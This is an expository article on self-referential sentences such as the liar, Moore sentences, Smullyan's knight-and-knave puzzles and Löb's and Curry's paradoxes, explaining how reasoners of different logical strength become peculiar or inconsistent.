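# Self-referential statements that destabilise reasoning agents, and how the reasoner's strength changes their effect

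## When does a sentence destabilise the one who reasons about it?

A self-referential sentence is about itself, either directly or by way of other sentences. Most are harmless. "This sentence contains four words" is false, because it contains five. Sentences about their own truth, such as "This sentence is not true", or about the beliefs of whoever considers them, such as "You will never believe this sentence", can destabilise a reasoner. Someone who takes one seriously may end up with a false belief, contradict themselves, alternate between two answers or never reach one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), historians often credit the oldest example to Eubulides the Megarian, who lived in the fourth century BC. In the twentieth century, logicians adapted such sentences to prove theorems about the limits of proof and computation.

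The effect of such a sentence depends on who is reasoning about it. The logician Raymond Smullyan illustrated this in *Forever Undecided* (1987) with an imaginary island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. An islander tells a visiting logician, "You will never know that I am a knight." She reasons that if he is a knave, his statement is false, so she will one day know that he is a knight. But nobody can know a falsehood, so he must be a knight. But now she knows that he is a knight, which he said she never would, so his statement was false and he is a knave, which contradicts her first conclusion.

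If the islander speaks the same words to a corpse, no contradiction arises. The corpse will never know that he is a knight, so his statement is true and he is one. Nor does a contradiction arise for a visitor who is deaf, or who hears the remark but never thinks about it again. To reach the contradiction, a visitor must hear the remark, work through the argument, notice that she now knows its conclusion, and believe the rules of the island throughout. Belief in the rules is the easiest of these to give up because, as Smullyan remarks, a contradiction would give her good grounds for doubting them.

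### The basic sentences

The liar sentence is "This sentence is not true." If it is true, its claim holds, so it is not true. If it is not true, its claim also holds, so it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains why allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false helps only with the variant "This sentence is false". A sentence that is neither true nor false is still not true, so the original argument applies again.

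The truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true." We can assume that it is true or that it is false without contradiction, and no fact determines which it is.

Neither sentence mentions a reasoner, meaning anything that forms beliefs by rules, whether an idealised person, a formal system that proves theorems, or a program. In sentences that do mention a reasoner, Smullyan writes Bp to mean that the reasoner believes the proposition p or will believe it at some time. For a formal system, Bp means that p is provable in the system. The sign ¬ means "not", and ↔ means "exactly when".

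A Moore sentence has the form "p, and I do not believe p". In G. E. Moore's 1942 example, a man says that he went to the pictures last Tuesday but does not believe that he did. This can be true, since people forget things, and anyone else can say it of him without oddity. But the man cannot believe it and be right, because believing the whole sentence includes believing its first half, which makes the second half false. His words can also mean "p, and I believe that p is false", which he can believe and be right about only if he holds contradictory beliefs about Tuesday.

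A sentence p is unbelieved-if-true for a reasoner that accepts p ↔ ¬Bp, meaning that p is true exactly when the reasoner never believes it. The islander produces one when he changes a word and says, "You will never *believe* that I am a knight." Let k be the proposition that he is a knight. By the rules of the island, k is true exactly when his statement is true, so a visitor who accepts the rules also accepts k ↔ ¬Bk. Suppose the rules do hold. Then k is false if she ever believes it and true if she never does, so she either believes a falsehood or misses a truth.

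Raleigh, in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, distinguishes this predicament from Moore's. Believing a Moore sentence makes it false, but failing to believe it does not make it true. If the man stayed at home on Tuesday, his sentence is false whatever he believes, so he can safely withhold belief. With p ↔ ¬Bp, however, not believing p makes p true, and a reasoner that knows it does not believe p has enough to prove p.

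### How a sentence comes to be about itself

The simplest way for a sentence to refer to itself is with the words "this sentence", but a name works as well. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, gives the name "Jack" to the sentence "Jack is short", which makes it a true sentence about its own length. He sees nothing circular in this, because the string of words exists before anyone interprets it, and people can name it as freely as they name anything else.

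Speakers can also refer to their own remarks by accident. Someone might write on a blackboard "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realising that he is in room 101. Two speakers can also refer to their own remarks indirectly, through each other's. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max says that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. Neither mentions their own words, yet Max's claim is true exactly when it is not true.

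Formal systems of arithmetic have no word for "this", and their sentences are about numbers. Self-reference is still possible because of the diagonal lemma. Each sentence is assigned a code number, so properties of sentences, such as being provable, can be treated as properties of numbers. According to the lemma, for any property the system can express, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. In symbols, for every formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ such that the system proves ψ ↔ φ(⟨ψ⟩), where ⟨ψ⟩ is the code number of ψ.

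Kripke compares the trick to the sentence "Every sentence on line 5 of this page is false", written as the only sentence on line 5. It refers to itself by describing where it is. Gödel showed that a sentence can instead refer to itself by describing its spelling. It makes a claim about all sentences spelled a certain way, and it is the only sentence spelled that way. Strictly speaking, ψ is still about numbers, but proofs use only the equivalence. For the property "is not provable", the lemma yields Gödel's sentence, which is the unbelieved-if-true sentence for provability.

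The visitor can refuse to believe the rules of the island, and then she has no reason to accept k ↔ ¬Bk. A formal system with enough arithmetic does not have this option, as Smullyan notes, because it proves an equivalence of this form from its own axioms.

The equivalence can also arise without any self-reference in the sentence's wording. Raleigh discusses a thought experiment by the philosophers Conee and Christensen in which a device makes people believe that their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in it. When a neurologist who knows this puts the device on, the ordinary claim "My brain is in that state" is true exactly when she does not believe it.

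### Grounded and ungrounded sentences

Some self-referential sentences have a perfectly good truth value and others do not. Kripke separates them by asking whether one can settle a sentence by following its references, step by step, down to facts that do not involve truth. Take three sentences:

A. Snow is white.
B. Sentence A is true.
C. Sentence C is true.

To evaluate B, we have to evaluate A, and to evaluate A, we look at snow. The search ends there, so B is grounded. To evaluate C, we have to evaluate C itself, so the search never ends and C is ungrounded. C is the truth-teller, which shows that an ungrounded sentence need not be contradictory. The liar sentence is ungrounded for the same reason, but it is also contradictory.

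The wording of a sentence usually does not reveal whether it is grounded. In Kripke's example, Jones asserts that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Ordinarily, one could check this by going through Nixon's assertions. But suppose they are evenly split between true and false, apart from one more, in which Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Suppose also that Jones has said nothing else about Watergate. If Jones is right, Nixon's extra assertion must be false, because otherwise most of them would not be false. But then Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, the extra assertion must be true, and then Jones is right. Both men may have spoken without realising this. Kripke concludes that no test of grammar or meaning can filter out paradoxical sentences in advance.

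The same words can work differently depending on where they appear. In *Pointers to Truth*, Gaifman (1992) writes "The sentence on line 1 is not true" on both line 1 and line 2. The sentence on line 1 refers to itself, which makes it a liar sentence, while the one on line 2 comments on that liar sentence and seems to be correct.

The reasoner's position matters even more for sentences about belief. The medieval philosopher John Buridan gave the example "You do not believe this sentence." Whether a person believes something is a fact about that person, so by Kripke's test this sentence is grounded and has a truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* points out that an outsider who monitors your opinion can work out whether the sentence is true, but you cannot use the same information. Only the person the sentence addresses has trouble with it. An outsider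 considering the liar sentence has no such fact to check.

### The breakdowns

To destabilise a reasoner is to cause one of five breakdowns, which the table gives in rough order of severity.

| Breakdown | What happens |
|---|---|
| False belief | The reasoner believes p, and p is false. |
| Peculiarity | The reasoner believes p and also believes that it does not believe p. |
| Inconsistency | The reasoner believes p and also believes ¬p. |
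| Alternation | The reasoner believes p, gives it up, believes it again, and so on without end. |
| No answer | The reasoner never arrives at a verdict on p. |

A single false belief is common and may do no further damage. Smullyan calls a reasoner "peculiar" if, for some p, it believes p and also believes that it does not believe p. The second belief is false, but the reasoner is not necessarily inconsistent, because p does not contradict "I do not believe p". Smullyan doubts that a human being could be in this state, though it is logically possible.

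Inconsistency is much worse because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. From p it follows that p is true or the moon is made of cheese, and from that and ¬p it follows that the moon is made of cheese. A reasoner that has inconsistent beliefs and draws all their classical consequences will therefore believe everything, so its beliefs will carry no information.

Alternating between answers and never reaching one are both failures to settle. They are hard to rank against inconsistency, since a reasoner that cannot settle one sentence may be sound on every other subject. Buridan's sentence is the simplest cause of alternation. A reader who believes it sees that it is false and gives it up, then sees that it is true. Because the sentence is in the present tense, its truth value changes every time she changes her mind. By contrast, a single moment of belief makes "You will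 never believe this" false for good, so a reasoner capable of changing its mind could then reject the sentence and be right. Something similar to alternation can happen with degrees of belief. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a friend with a brain scanner who makes a claim about how confident you will be in that very claim, and concludes that your confidence should oscillate within a narrow band.

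An alternating reasoner has an opinion at any given moment. Other reasoners never reach an answer, and the typical example is a program that runs for ever. In 1937 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. The proof supposes that such a program exists and builds another that halts on its own code exactly when the supposed decider outputs "no". Any real program that attempts the task must therefore give a wrong answer or none on some input. Deliberately refusing to call a sentence true or false differs from failing to answer, because a logician who accepts Kripke's theory, which assigns the liar sentence the value "undefined", has reached a verdict about the sentence.

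### Three kinds of strength, and self-trust

Which breakdown occurs, if any, depends on the strength of the reasoner, and "strength" can mean three things.

One factor is power of inference, which is how much the reasoner can conclude from what it already believes. The visitor who walks away uses none. The simplest reasoner Smullyan studies has a great deal, since it believes every tautology (a statement that is true by its logical form alone) and believes q whenever it believes both p and "if p then q". In a formal system, power of inference also includes arithmetic, which the diagonal lemma needs to construct self-referential sentences.

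The logician Jaakko Hintikka took it as an axiom that anyone who believes p also believes that they believe p. *Moore's Paradox and the logic of belief* (2020) rejects the axiom, arguing that a belief about the weather and a belief about that belief are two mental states with different contents, and a person can have one without the other. On the island, a visitor who concluded that the islander was a knight, but did not notice that she had come to believe it, would never reach the contradiction. Smullyan grades his reasoners largely by how much they know about their own beliefs.

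The last sense of strength is time, or computation. There are infinitely many tautologies, so believing them all requires, in Smullyan's phrase, "something like immortality". He assumes only that the reasoner reaches each conclusion sooner or later. People and programs stop much earlier, possibly before the step where the trouble begins. The time a reasoner needs may also depend on another reasoner. In 1964 Michael Scriven imagined a Predictor trying to foresee the choices of an Avoider, who duplicates the Predictor's calculations to escape prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected that the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Even if each can finish against any given opponent, it does not follow that both can finish against each other.

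A reasoner that comes to trust itself, believing that its own beliefs are true or at least consistent, gains a premise that may be false. Self-trust is not a form of strength, because it does not improve the reasoner's logic or its ability to observe its own beliefs, or give it more time. Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if, for every p, it believes that if it ever believes p, then p is true. Conceit differs from accuracy, since a reasoner might never believe anything false and yet have no opinion about whether its beliefs are true. It also differs from self-knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), named after Löb's theorem on what follows from believing "if I believe p, then p", considers an agent who knows exactly what she does and does not know, and removes the general assumption that whatever she knows is true. Her self-knowledge is then compatible with self-reference.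 For each thing she actually knows, she still knows that it is true, and she gives up only the guarantee that covers every proposition in advance.

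## What does "you will never believe this" do to reasoners of different strength?

In *Forever Undecided*, an islander tells reasoners of each of Smullyan's grades, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The remark can make a reasoner peculiar or inconsistent, but only if the reasoner trusts itself to some extent. The reasoner's grade determines how much self-trust this takes and how severe the effect is.

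Each reasoner believes the rules of the island, so it accepts k ↔ ¬Bk, where k is the proposition that the islander is a knight. Such an equivalence can also arise without the island. If a theology professor tells a student, "God exists if and only if you will never believe that God exists", and the student believes the professor, the student accepts an equivalence of the same form. So p can stand for any sentence for which the reasoner accepts p ↔ ¬Bp. The proofs also use → for "if ... then", & for "and", and ⊥ for a contradiction. B⊥ means that the reasoner believes a contradiction, i.e. that it is inconsistent.

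### The types of reasoner

The lowest grade of reasoner, type 1, knows all of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It need not have any beliefs about its own beliefs. The other types add such beliefs. Each condition in the table holds for every p and q.

| Type | Condition | What the reasoner can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It believes every tautology, and if it believes p and p → q, it believes q | Use propositional logic |
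| 1* | It is of type 1, and if it believes p → q, it believes Bp → Bq | Foresee where a belief would lead it |
| 2 | It is of type 1, and it believes (Bp & B(p → q)) → Bq | Know that it draws conclusions from its beliefs |
| 3 | It is of type 2, and if it believes p, it believes Bp | Notice each of its beliefs |
| 4 | It is of type 3, and it believes Bp → BBp | Know that it notices them |

Types 1* and 2 are easy to confuse. Suppose a visitor believes that if it rains, the road gets wet. If she is of type 1*, she also believes that if she ever believes it is raining, she will believe the road is wet. If she is of type 2, she knows the rule that she draws conclusions from her beliefs, but she may not know that she holds this belief about rain and roads, in which case she cannot apply the rule to it. A type 3 reasoner can, because it notices that it holds the belief. Every type 3 reasoner is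 therefore also of type 1*.

Smullyan calls a reasoner "normal" if, whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Type 3 reasoners are normal but may not know it, and a type 4 reasoner is a type 3 reasoner that does. The hierarchy stops there because a type 4 reasoner also knows that it is of type 4. It believes each of the conditions that define its type, and since it is normal, it believes that it believes them. A type 4 reasoner can prove about itself anything that an outsider can prove about all type 4 reasoners using propositional logic.

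### Believing oneself always accurate

In symbols, a conceited reasoner believes Bp → p for every p. For a type 1 reasoner, trusting itself about the islander's sentence alone is enough to cause trouble:

1. It accepts p ↔ ¬Bp, so it believes Bp → ¬p.
2. It trusts itself about p, so it believes Bp → p.
3. By these two beliefs, Bp would make p both true and false. So it believes ¬Bp.
4. From ¬Bp and p ↔ ¬Bp, it concludes p.

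The reasoner now believes p and also believes that it does not believe p, so it is peculiar. Its belief in ¬Bp is false whether or not the island's rules hold. If they do, p is false too, because the islander said that the reasoner would never believe him a knight, which makes him a knave. The reasoner does not contradict itself, however, because a type 1 reasoner need not notice that it has come to believe p.

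A reasoner who is accurate, but has no opinion about whether she is, can hear the islander's remark without coming to believe anything false. Smullyan presents this case as a puzzle about a visitor who never believes anything false. An outsider can argue that if the islander were a knave, his remark would be false, so the visitor would come to believe that he is a knight, which would be a false belief. Since she has no false beliefs, he is a knight. The visitor knows as much logic as the outsider, but she cannot use this argument because it assumes that she is accurate, and she does not have that premise. If she adopted it, she would conclude that the islander is a knight, which would make his remark false and him a knave, so she would no longer be accurate.

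### Believing oneself never peculiar

Believing that one is always right is arrogant. Believing that one will never be peculiar is much more modest, and Smullyan calls it "a perfectly reasonable assumption". In symbols, the reasoner believes ¬(Bp & B¬Bp). This is enough to harm a type 1* reasoner:

1. It believes p → ¬Bp, so, being of type 1*, it believes Bp → B¬Bp.
2. It therefore believes that if it ever believed p, it would be peculiar.
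3. It is sure that it will never be peculiar, so it believes ¬Bp.
4. From ¬Bp and p ↔ ¬Bp, it concludes p.

The reasoner has become peculiar because it assumed that it never would. An ordinary type 1 reasoner can safely hold the same assumption because it cannot take the first step, which is to foresee that believing p would lead it to believe ¬Bp.

A peculiar type 1* reasoner can remain consistent, but only if it never believes of any sentence that it believes it. Suppose it believed some sentence of the form Bq. For any sentence r that it believes, it also believes q → r, since that follows from r. Being of type 1*, it then believes Bq → Br, and hence Br. Since it believes p, it would therefore believe Bp, which contradicts its belief in ¬Bp. One reasoner that meets the condition believes, of every sentence, that it never believes that sentence.

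The same assumption does more damage to a type 3 reasoner. Every type 3 reasoner is of type 1*, so the four steps go through as before and it comes to believe p and ¬Bp. But a type 3 reasoner is also normal, so because it believes p, it believes Bp. Bp and ¬Bp contradict each other, and the reasoner knows enough logic to derive every proposition from a contradiction, so it will believe everything.

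### The consistency predicament

A type 4 reasoner needs only to believe that it is consistent, which in symbols is ¬B⊥. Smullyan calls what follows the consistency predicament:

1. It believes Bp → B¬Bp, as the type 1* reasoner did.
2. It knows that it is normal, so it believes Bp → BBp.
3. It therefore believes that if it ever believed p, it would believe both Bp and ¬Bp. It knows that this would make it inconsistent, so it believes Bp → B⊥.
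4. It believes ¬B⊥, so it believes ¬Bp.
5. From ¬Bp and p ↔ ¬Bp, it concludes p.
6. It notices that it believes p, so it believes Bp, which contradicts the fourth step.

Together, the results are as follows.

| Type | Self-trust that suffices | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I am always accurate" | Peculiarity |
| 1* | "I am never peculiar" | Peculiarity |
| 3 | "I am never peculiar" | Inconsistency |
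| 4 | "I am consistent" | Inconsistency |

The self-trust in the table becomes more modest from top to bottom. A reasoner that is always accurate is never peculiar, because a peculiar reasoner has a false belief. A type 1 reasoner that is never peculiar is also consistent, because an inconsistent one believes everything, including some p together with ¬Bp. At each step down, either a more modest belief is enough to cause damage or the damage is worse.

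In the proofs, all four reasoners infer p from ¬Bp, so they need some reason to believe ¬Bp. The type 1 reasoner needs a strong assumption because it knows nothing about the effects of its own beliefs. The type 4 reasoner can work out that believing p would make it inconsistent, so it only has to assume that it will stay consistent. The damage gets worse at type 3 because a reasoner of that type, once it believes p, also believes that it believes p.

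Rewording the remark as "You will believe that I am a knave" does not help the reasoner, who then accepts k ↔ B¬k. If q is the proposition that the islander is not a knight, the reasoner also accepts q ↔ ¬Bq, so all four results apply to q.

A type 4 reasoner that has heard the remark can prove that if it ever believes in its own consistency, it will become inconsistent. Smullyan says that such a reasoner is afraid to believe in its own consistency. He shows that this fear is always justified, even for a normal reasoner of type 1 that has heard no strange remark and got the fear from someone who had no grounds for it. Suppose the reasoner believes "If I ever believe that I am consistent, I will become inconsistent", and then comes to believe that it is consistent. It notices this belief, concludes that it will become inconsistent, and now believes both that it will and that it will not.

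### Reasoners without self-trust

If the reasoner does not trust itself, the remark does it no harm. *Forever Undecided* shows that a consistent, normal type 1 reasoner will never believe p. If it did, it would also believe Bp, because it is normal, and it would infer ¬Bp from p and p ↔ ¬Bp, so it would be inconsistent.

The reasoner could go wrong by believing that the islander is a knave. It would then believe Bk, meaning that it will one day believe he is a knight, but it never would. Smullyan compares this to a cheque marked "payable at some bank" in a world with infinitely many banks. Each bank that refuses the cheque leaves infinitely many others to try, so the holder can never prove that the person who wrote it lied. To rule this out, Smullyan assumes that the reasoner is stable, meaning that it believes p whenever it believes that it believes p. A reasoner that is consistent, normal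 and stable will stay undecided about the islander for ever.

A slightly different remark, Smullyan's version of a sentence J. Barkley Rosser found for formal systems, makes stability unnecessary. The islander says, "You will never believe I'm a knight before you believe I'm a knave", and the visitor remembers the order in which she forms her beliefs. Suppose she is consistent and comes to believe that he is a knight. She has not believed that he is a knave, so she will remember that "knight" came first. That makes his remark false, so she concludes that he is a knave, which contradicts her belief. If she instead comes to believe that he is a knave, she will remember that "knave" came first. That makes his remark true, so she concludes that he is a knight, which again contradicts her belief. She can therefore stay consistent only by holding neither belief.

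A reasoner doesn't need much strength to be left undecided. Suppose an islander says, "Paul will never believe that I'm a knight." Even if Paul knows no logic and has never visited the island, he will never believe that the islander is a knight as long as he has no false beliefs, because believing it would make the remark false and the islander a knave. So the remark is true and the islander is a knight, which means Paul will never believe that the islander is a knave either.

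A type 4 reasoner is also undecided, but it knows what the answer depends on. It has already proved Bp → B⊥. It also knows that an inconsistent reasoner believes everything, so it believes B⊥ → Bp. Together with p ↔ ¬Bp, these give p ↔ ¬B⊥, so the reasoner believes that the islander is a knight exactly when the reasoner itself is consistent. If it assumed its own consistency, it could conclude that the islander is a knight, but that assumption would make it inconsistent.

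### "You will never correctly believe that I am a knight"

The islander first said, "You will never know that I am a knight," which seemed to let the visitor prove that the islander was both a knight and a knave. Smullyan notes that "correctly believe", meaning to believe something true, can replace "know" here. The remark then gives k ↔ ¬(k & Bk).

He resolves the puzzle by arguing that the situation he described could never arise. If the rules of the island hold, and a type 1 visitor believes them, no islander can say this to her. If one did, she would believe that he is a knight, because her original proof of this uses only the rules and propositional logic. Since the rules hold, she would be right. But her correct belief would make his statement false, and the rules don't allow a knight to make a false statement.

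This argument doesn't require the visitor to notice her own beliefs or to trust them. The conceited visitor in the earlier proof had to assume that whatever she believes is true, but that assumption is unnecessary here because a correct belief is true by definition. The islander can make the "believe" remark on an island where the rules hold, and the visitor may or may not come to harm. If he says "correctly believe" instead, the rules cannot be true if she believes them.

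She might still believe the rules on an island where they do not hold. She would then believe k ↔ ¬(k & Bk), which is equivalent to k & ¬Bk. If k is false, k & Bk is false, so ¬(k & Bk) is true and the equivalence fails. So k must be true, and Bk must then be false. The islander who tells her that she will never correctly believe he is a knight has in effect told her, "I am a knight, and you will never believe it."

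### Moore-like remarks

"I am a knight, and you will never believe it" resembles a Moore sentence, except that it concerns someone else's beliefs and covers all future times. A type 1 reasoner that accepts p & ¬Bp believes p and believes that it does not believe p, which makes it peculiar. A type 3 reasoner also believes that it does believe p, so it is inconsistent. In both cases the remark is false, because the reasoner does believe p.

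These reasoners need no self-trust, because the Moore-like remark includes both p and ¬Bp. The equivalence p ↔ ¬Bp leaves open whether p is true, and a reasoner given only the equivalence needs a further assumption to derive ¬Bp.

The islander could also say, "I am a knight, but you will believe that I am a knave." The effect on a type 4 reasoner is milder. It believes that he is a knight and knows that it believes this. It also believes that it will believe he is a knave, and it knows that holding both beliefs would make it inconsistent, so it concludes that it is or will become inconsistent. This conclusion does not make the reasoner inconsistent, but it must have at least one false belief, because either the belief that it is inconsistent is false or it believes a contradiction. If the islander was telling the truth, the reasoner will come to believe that he is a knave, and then it will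 be inconsistent.

Holliday and Icard, in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, call the present-tense remark "p is true but you do not know p" self-refuting because it never remains true once someone has announced it. Someone who is told "It is raining, but you do not know that it is" can learn that it is raining. The remark was true when the speaker made it and became false because the listener believed its first half. She can consistently believe both that it is raining and that she did not know it a moment ago. She cannot accept "It is raining, but you will never believe it" in this way, because "never" also covers the time after she hears the remark.

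### Unbelievable sentences in modal logic

Smullyan's types have close relatives in modal logic, where logicians describe a reasoner by the situations it considers possible. The reasoner believes a sentence if the sentence is true in every one of those situations. The basic logic, K, puts no restriction on what the reasoner considers possible. Other logics add principles to K, and their names list the additions:

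- D, belief consistency: the reasoner always considers at least one situation possible, so it never believes a contradiction.
- 4, positive introspection: if it believes p, it believes that it believes p. This is what Smullyan calls being normal.
- 5, negative introspection: if it does not believe p, it believes that it does not believe p.

KD45, which has all three, is a standard logic of belief. S5, a standard logic of knowledge, also requires the actual situation to be among those the reasoner considers possible, so everything it believes is true.

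Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, calls a sentence unbelievable in a logic if the logic allows no situation where the reasoner believes it. No sentence is unbelievable in K, because K allows a reasoner that considers nothing possible, and such a reasoner believes everything. In KD, the only unbelievable sentences are those that cannot be true. "It is raining, and I do not believe that it is" can be true, so a reasoner in KD can believe it.

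Yamada proves this with an example that needs only two situations, Wet and Dry. In Wet it is raining, and the reasoner considers only Dry possible. In Dry it is not raining, and the reasoner considers only Wet possible. The Moore sentence is true in Wet, since it is raining there and the reasoner believes that it is not. In Dry, the reasoner believes the Moore sentence, because the sentence is true in the only situation it considers possible. It wrongly believes that it is raining, and it also wrongly believes that it does not believe this, which makes it peculiar in Smullyan's terms.

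Positive introspection rules this example out. The reasoner in Dry believes that it is raining, so it would also have to believe that it believes this. But it already believes that it does not, and contradictory beliefs are impossible under D. The Moore sentence therefore cannot be believed in any logic that has both D and 4, including KD45. Negative introspection does not have the same effect. Yamada gives a three-situation example in which a reasoner in KD5 believes the Moore sentence.

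Even in KD45, a reasoner can believe that there is some truth it does not believe. Yamada's example is the sentence "Either p is true and I do not believe it, or q is true and I do not believe it." Suppose p and q each say that a different suspect is guilty. A reasoner may be sure that one of the two is guilty without believing that either one in particular is. It can then believe Yamada's sentence and be right, although it could not believe either half. In S5, where announcing a sentence removes every situation in which it is false, the unbelievable sentences are exactly those that eventually become false if announced repeatedly.

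Rieger argues in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic* that introspection matters less to Moore's sentence than it first appears. Of the logics he compares, the weakest in which nobody can believe a Moore sentence is K5c. It adds to K the converse of negative introspection: if a reasoner believes that it does not believe p, then it does not believe p. In other words, the reasoner is never peculiar. A reasoner could meet this condition without noticing any of its beliefs. Rieger points out that the aim of avoiding false beliefs is enough to justify K5c, since a peculiar reasoner is wrong about what it believes.

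### Immunity to one sentence and exposure to another

The situations Wet and Dry also show that the last row of Smullyan's table requires type 4. In Wet, it is raining and the reasoner does not believe that it is. In Dry, it is not raining and the reasoner believes that it is. So in both situations, it is raining exactly when the reasoner does not believe it, which is p ↔ ¬Bp. A reasoner whose beliefs are just the sentences true in both situations is of type 3. It accepts p ↔ ¬Bp, and it believes itself consistent because in neither situation does the reasoner believe a contradiction. It is also consistent, since all its beliefs are true in Wet. A type 3 reasoner that accepts p ↔ ¬Bp can therefore believe itself consistent without becoming inconsistent, which a type 4 reasoner cannot do.

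KD45 gives no such protection. A reasoner in KD45 believes every theorem, including that it is consistent. Positive introspection makes it a reasoner of type 4. If its language contains a sentence p for which p ↔ ¬Bp is a theorem, it becomes inconsistent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* reaches the same conclusion using Löb's theorem. Defenders of KD45 can reply that its language contains no such sentences, but the paper objects that a logic without them is unsuitable for agents like humans, who can think about self-referential sentences.

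The paper itself proposes dropping positive introspection, keeping belief consistency, and adding a principle of "reasonable belief", by which a reasoner believes a statement only if it considers it possible that it knows the statement. Löb's theorem no longer follows, but the islander's remark still makes the reasoner inconsistent, by the argument Smullyan found for type 3 reasoners. Nobody can know a Moore sentence, because knowing "p, and I do not believe p" would mean both believing p and not believing it. A reasoner that obeys the new principle therefore never believes a Moore sentence; that is, it is never peculiar. This is a theorem of the logic, so the reasoner believes it. The reasoner is also of type 3, and a type 3 reasoner that believes it is never peculiar becomes inconsistent once it accepts p ↔ ¬Bp.

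The same argument works for K5c and for every logic of this kind in which Moore sentences are unbelievable. Such a logic can exclude Moorean beliefs or admit a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not itself believed, but doing both makes the logic inconsistent. KD can admit the self-referential sentence, but it allows a reasoner to believe "It is raining, and I do not believe that it is." The conflict arises only because the reasoner believes the theorems of its own logic. If a reasoner were never in fact peculiar and had no opinion about whether it ever would be, neither sentence would harm it.

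### Refusing to believe the speaker

A visitor to the island has a simpler defence. Smullyan advises anyone who hears "You will never believe that I am a knight" to stop believing the rules of the island. The student can likewise refuse to believe the theology professor. Either of them can then keep believing in their own consistency, because without the premise p ↔ ¬Bp none of the proofs work. The same refusal works against the Moore-like remark.

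If the visitor refuses and never believes that the islander is a knight, he may well be one, and his remark may be true. She will then have rejected a true account of the island to protect her other beliefs. That is a much smaller error than believing everything, and she has no better option if she wants to keep her self-trust.

A formal system of arithmetic can avoid an equivalence of the form p ↔ ¬Bp only by giving up some of the arithmetic from which it follows, because the diagonal lemma makes the equivalence a theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics* quotes Smullyan's 1986 paper *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves*, which describes "a complete parallelism" between logicians who believe propositions and systems that prove them. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) shows that the equivalence is one ingredient of the classical proof of Gödel's second incompleteness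 theorem.

In terms of provability, the last row of Smullyan's table is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if a type 4 system of this sort can prove its own consistency, it is inconsistent. Ordinary arithmetic is a consistent type 4 system, so it cannot prove its own consistency.

Smullyan objects to popular accounts that conclude from this that nobody can know whether arithmetic is consistent. Mathematicians can prove that it is, using methods that go beyond arithmetic. A system's proof of its own consistency would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent system of type 1 proves everything, including its own consistency. Smullyan compares relying on such a proof to trusting a man because he says that he always tells the truth.

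## Why does trusting one's own beliefs lead a strong reasoner to believe anything?

A type 4 reasoner that accepts the islander's remark becomes inconsistent if it believes itself consistent. In 1955 the German mathematician Martin Löb proved a theorem that covers other kinds of self-trust. Suppose a type 4 reasoner believes "If I ever believe p, then p is true" about a single sentence p. Given a suitable self-referential sentence, it will come to believe p, whatever p is. The proof closely resembles a paradox that the American logician Haskell Curry published in 1942.

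### Curry's sentence

Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then all numbers are prime", and call it C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) sets out a short argument that seems to prove that all numbers are prime:

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then what C says holds: if C is true, all numbers are prime.
3. From steps 1 and 2, all numbers are prime.
4. So if C is true, all numbers are prime. This no longer depends on the supposition.
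5. Step 4 is exactly what C says, so C is true.
6. From steps 4 and 5, all numbers are prime.

Any other claim could replace the one about primes. Curry's own versions concerned properties, and the version about truth came from Löb's work. A referee, whom historians have identified as the logician Leon Henkin, noticed that Löb's method of proof led to a paradox in ordinary language.

Curry's argument is harder to accept than the liar paradox because it does not use the word "not". Some logicians accept that the liar sentence is both true and not true, and adopt a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every other claim. The philosopher Graham Priest, who defends this view of the liar, points out in Inference (2021) that nobody can accept Curry's argument in the same way, because it proves every claim directly. The usual response is to deny that every sentence is true exactly when what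 it says holds. Other logicians keep that principle and weaken the logic.

### The cure that works if you believe in it

The islander can make a similar remark about belief, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then p is true." A visitor who believes the rules of the island then accepts k ↔ (Bk → p). She cannot repeat Curry's argument, because it relies on the step from "C is true" to C itself. If she supposes that she will believe the islander is a knight, it follows only that she will believe his remark, and perhaps p as well. To conclude p itself, she has to trust her own belief in p.

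In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan gives a type 4 reasoner a reason for this trust. The reasoner has rheumatism and hopes that the island's mineral baths will help. Its doctor explains that the cure is largely psychological and will work if the reasoner believes it will. The reasoner trusts the doctor and takes the cure, but then begins to worry because it has no evidence that the cure will work, or that it will ever believe the cure will work. An islander tells it, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

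This does not sound like much help, since the islander may be a knave. But let p be the proposition that the cure will work. The reasoner can now argue as follows:

1. By the rules of the island, it believes k ↔ (Bk → p).
2. If it ever believes k, it will believe what the islander said. So it believes Bk → B(Bk → p).
3. It knows that it notices its own beliefs, so it believes Bk → BBk.
4. By steps 2 and 3, if it ever believes k, it will believe both Bk → p and Bk, and will infer p. So it believes Bk → Bp.
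5. It trusts the doctor, so it believes Bp → p. Together with step 4, this gives Bk → p.
6. That is what the islander said, so it concludes k.
7. It notices that it believes k, so it believes Bk.
8. From Bk and Bk → p, it concludes p.

The reasoner now believes that the cure will work, so if the doctor was right, it will. The rules of the island don't have to be true, as long as the reasoner believes them.

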